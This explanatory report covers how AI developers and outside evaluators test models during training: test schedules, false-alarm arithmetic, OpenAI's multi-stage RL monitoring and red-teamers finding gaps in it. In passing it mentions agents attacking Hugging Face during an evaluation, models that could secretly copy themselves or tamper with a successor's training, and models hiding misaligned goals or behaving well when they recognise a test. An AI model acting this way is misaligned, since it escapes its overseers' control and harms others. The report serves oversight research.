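| Google DeepMind | 2024: aim to test at every sixfold increase, and for every three months of fine-tuning progress | 2025: test regularly, with an alert threshold |

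Anthropic had an intermediate version from 2024, using a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed a comprehensive one. A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods, required the comprehensive assessment.

Scheduling tests by multiples of compute spaces them unevenly over a training run. Suppose a developer's last tested model used 1 unit of effective compute and the new one will use 16. Testing at every doubling means tests at 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, with none between the halfway point and the end. Testing at every fourfold increase means tests at 4 and 16 units, with none between the first quarter of the run and the end. Testing at every sixfold increase means a single test at 6 units, because the next would be due at 36.

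These gaps are reasonable if each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of ability, which is roughly how pre-training improves many skills. They are less suitable when the developer changes the kind of training. In the ASAP experiment, the biggest jump came in the stage that introduced agent trajectories and a longer context. Tracking compute would not have singled out that stage, but testing at the start and end of every stage would have caught the jump. Reinforcement learning and new tools can also change what a model does without a fourfold increase in compute. The EU code's broader choice of trigger points is therefore an improvement if developers use it to add tests rather than avoid them.

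### Spending a budget of 400 units

To see what a developer gains and loses by testing more often, suppose the testing budget for a training run is 400 units, a full suite uses 100, and a short test uses 3.

The developer could run four evenly spaced full tests, with the last at the end of training. A dangerous skill that appeared just after one of them would then go unnoticed for a quarter of the run.

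Alternatively, the developer could run one full test at the end, keep 100 units in reserve for a second, and use 198 units for 66 short tests. This would shrink the gap between tests from 25% of the run to about 1.5%. But if each short test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the 66 tests would raise 66 × 0.05 = 3.3 false alarms on average, and the reserve is enough for only one full follow-up test.

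A stricter alarm rule reduces false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect. The next table assumes that the short test's errors follow a bell curve and are independent between tests. It also assumes that a real change raises the model's score by two standard errors, which is 8 percentage points for a short test with a standard error of 4 points. Each row shows the results of setting the alarm for a given false-alarm rate.

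| False-alarm rate per test | Average false alarms in 66 tests | Chance of at least one false alarm | Chance that a single test notices the change | Average number of tests until one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 | 97% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 0.7 | 48% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.07 | 6% | 14% | 7.3 |

With the 5% rule, a false alarm will almost certainly use up the reserve, so a real alarm later in the run may get no follow-up. The reserve will probably still be available when the developer needs it with the 0.1% rule, but detecting the change takes about seven tests, or 11% of the run. A smaller change that raises the score by only one standard error takes about 11 tests to detect with the 1% rule and about 55, or most of the run, with the 0.1% rule.

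Repeating the short test after an alarm works better than simply raising the threshold. Suppose the developer keeps the 5% rule but runs the full suite only if a second short test, run immediately on the same checkpoint, also raises an alarm. The probability of two false alarms in a row is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The repeats use about 10 units, which leaves enough for short tests at 63 checkpoints. On average, these would lead to 0.16 unnecessary follow-ups, and the two tests would have a 41% chance (0.64 × 0.64) of detecting a real change at each checkpoint. Both figures are better than under the 1% rule with the same budget, because the developer runs extra tests only at checkpoints that have already raised an alarm.

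The developer could also limit each follow-up to the tasks relevant to the alarm. If the alarm concerns hacking and hacking tasks make up a quarter of the full suite, the reserve would cover four follow-ups instead of one. But raising a separate alarm for each skill would produce more false alarms. With four skills and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the 66 tests would produce about 13.

All these calculations assume independent errors, but the errors in a fixed short test are correlated. If its items don't cover a new skill, the test will miss it at all 66 checkpoints and in the immediate repeat. The same is true if the token budget is too small for the skill to show. The developer can reduce the problem by drawing new items for the repeat, but the full test at the end is still necessary.

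Google DeepMind's alert threshold has to allow for error as well as for the time between tests. In symbols,

A = T − g − m

where T is the dangerous level, g is how much the score could rise before the next test, and m is a margin for error. Suppose T is 50% and the score rises steadily by 40 points over the run. With four full tests, g is 10 points. If the margin is two standard errors of 1 point each, the alert threshold is 50 − 10 − 2 = 38%. With 66 short tests, g is only 0.6 points, but two standard errors now come to 8 points, so the alert threshold is about 41%. Testing 16 times as often gives the developer only 3 more points of room.

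Frequent tests have a bigger advantage when progress is uneven. If the score could rise by 17 points in one quarter of the run, as much as in stage 3 of the ASAP experiment, the alert threshold for the full tests would have to fall to 31%. The threshold for the short tests would stay at about 41%, unless most of the rise came between two consecutive checkpoints.

### Reinforcement learning, where training itself can do harm

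A base model normally has no tools, so a dangerous skill does no harm during pre-training, and a test every few weeks may be enough. In RL with tools, the model runs commands during training, so it can do damage between tests.

The incidents of 2026 involved models that could already act. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

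OpenAI responded by monitoring the model's behaviour continuously during training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators use more compute the further a case goes.

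If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This default is much stricter than the one in the schedule above, where a developer without funds for a follow-up has to decide what to do about an unexplained alarm.

The monitoring covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It adds roughly 20% to the compute that the monitored models use to write their output (inference compute), although this varies a lot between kinds of work. OpenAI will not pass this cost on to customers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

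Monitoring is much better than periodic tests at catching rare harmful actions because it uses trials the developer is running anyway. Suppose an RL run contains a million trials and the model does something harmful in one of every 10,000. A monitor that checks every trial has about 100 chances to catch the behaviour, while a separate test of 300 trials would miss it 97% of the time. Monitoring needs several stages to reduce the number of false alarms that reach people. If the classifiers wrongly flag one trial in 1,000, they send 1,000 harmless trials to the investigators. If the investigators wrongly confirm one in 100 of those, people have ten false alarms to deal with.

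Monitoring can still miss things. METR's *Updates* (2026) reports that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March also found several. Monitoring also can't reveal a skill that none of the training tasks call for, so it doesn't replace capability tests.

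### What developers report about testing during training

Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, describe dangerous-capability tests on several snapshots of a model during training. The company judges the trend across snapshots as well as the version it plans to release. It has also used internal deployment as a trigger for testing. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a 24-hour alignment review before an early version went into wide use inside the company. A day is enough to run many automated tests in parallel, but probably not to read many trajectories carefully.

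OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 on the latest models it meant to deploy. In August it was still holding its largest planned RL run while it did smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved. Testing smaller runs first is another way to save money, because they cost less and the company can find their problems before it starts the expensive run, but this works only if the larger run produces the same behaviors.

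OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. Running the old evaluations at 66 checkpoints would probably not have helped, because they didn't test for these failures.

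These accounts mostly concern models that can already follow instructions and use tools. Public results from agentic tests during pre-training are much rarer. One of the few examples is Qin and colleagues' use of ASAP to test nine checkpoints.

### What METR asks for outside evaluators

Outsiders can rarely run dozens of tests during a training run, because they depend on the developer for access. On 14 October 2026, METR proposed better terms. It asked developers to let evaluators interview staff in private, allow timely publication of assessments, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. These terms determine what evaluators can see and publish, and would be useful however often they test.

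Anthropic announced new arrangements the next day. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

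METR had worked under weaker terms until then. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their assessment entirely on the company's own report and called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Their review of the August report came out on 20 October, and METR's review of another section followed on 5 November. A review published two months after a report can improve the next one, but is too late to affect a training run that has already finished.

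OpenAI began a pilot with four outside assessors in November. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive promised. The pilot does include access to training checkpoints. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to check, among other claims, that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. OpenAI says the outside assessments complement its safety cases, which are structured arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

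### More tests or better ones

The main argument for testing more often is that the risk starts before release. In January 2025, METR wrote that testing before deployment was not an adequate way to manage that risk. Apollo Research adds that a model could run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with its successor's training, long before the public can use it. GovAI recommends continuous outside assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also supports periodic outside assessment of internal use, and METR tentatively planned its next round for late 2026.

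*We need 3rd party training run assessments* gives a different reason to examine intermediate checkpoints. A developer may want to claim that no checkpoint was gaming its training in pursuit of a badly misaligned goal. A test of the finished model could not support this claim, since the model might have learned to hide the goal by then. Outsiders have little reason to believe the claim because the evidence is confidential, but an independent evaluator could inspect it and publish only the conclusion.

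Other evaluators are more worried about the quality of each test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from results beyond the settings of a test. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, want evaluators to examine whole trajectories, and report that several agents already cost tens of thousands of dollars each to evaluate on ExploitBench. Reading trajectories properly adds to the cost, so developers who do it will be able to afford fewer tests.

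The case for deeper testing is stronger when models can recognise tests, because a light test could then give the same false reassurance every time. Apollo Research (2026) therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings (white-box access), which might show that the model has recognised a test even when it doesn't say so.

Time is as scarce as money. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to the evaluators' voluntary standard. At that rate, one team could complete about three in a quarter, with no time left to write the reports. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that he expects the shortage of time to get worse. More frequent full evaluations by outsiders would therefore require more evaluators or much less thorough work.

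Embedded evaluators could avoid part of this conflict, because they can examine the developer's frequent tests without repeating them. They could check that the developer set the alarm threshold before seeing the results, that it followed up on alarms, and that the short test covers the skills that matter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

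Frequent light tests and occasional full ones address different dangers. Light tests are good at catching a known skill that is growing faster than expected, and are most useful while the developer can still change the training. They do little against a failure that nobody has thought to test for, or a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. With a fixed budget, a developer should probably run full tests when something important changes, such as the start of RL with tools or the first internal deployment, rather than space them evenly, and use short tests and monitoring in between.
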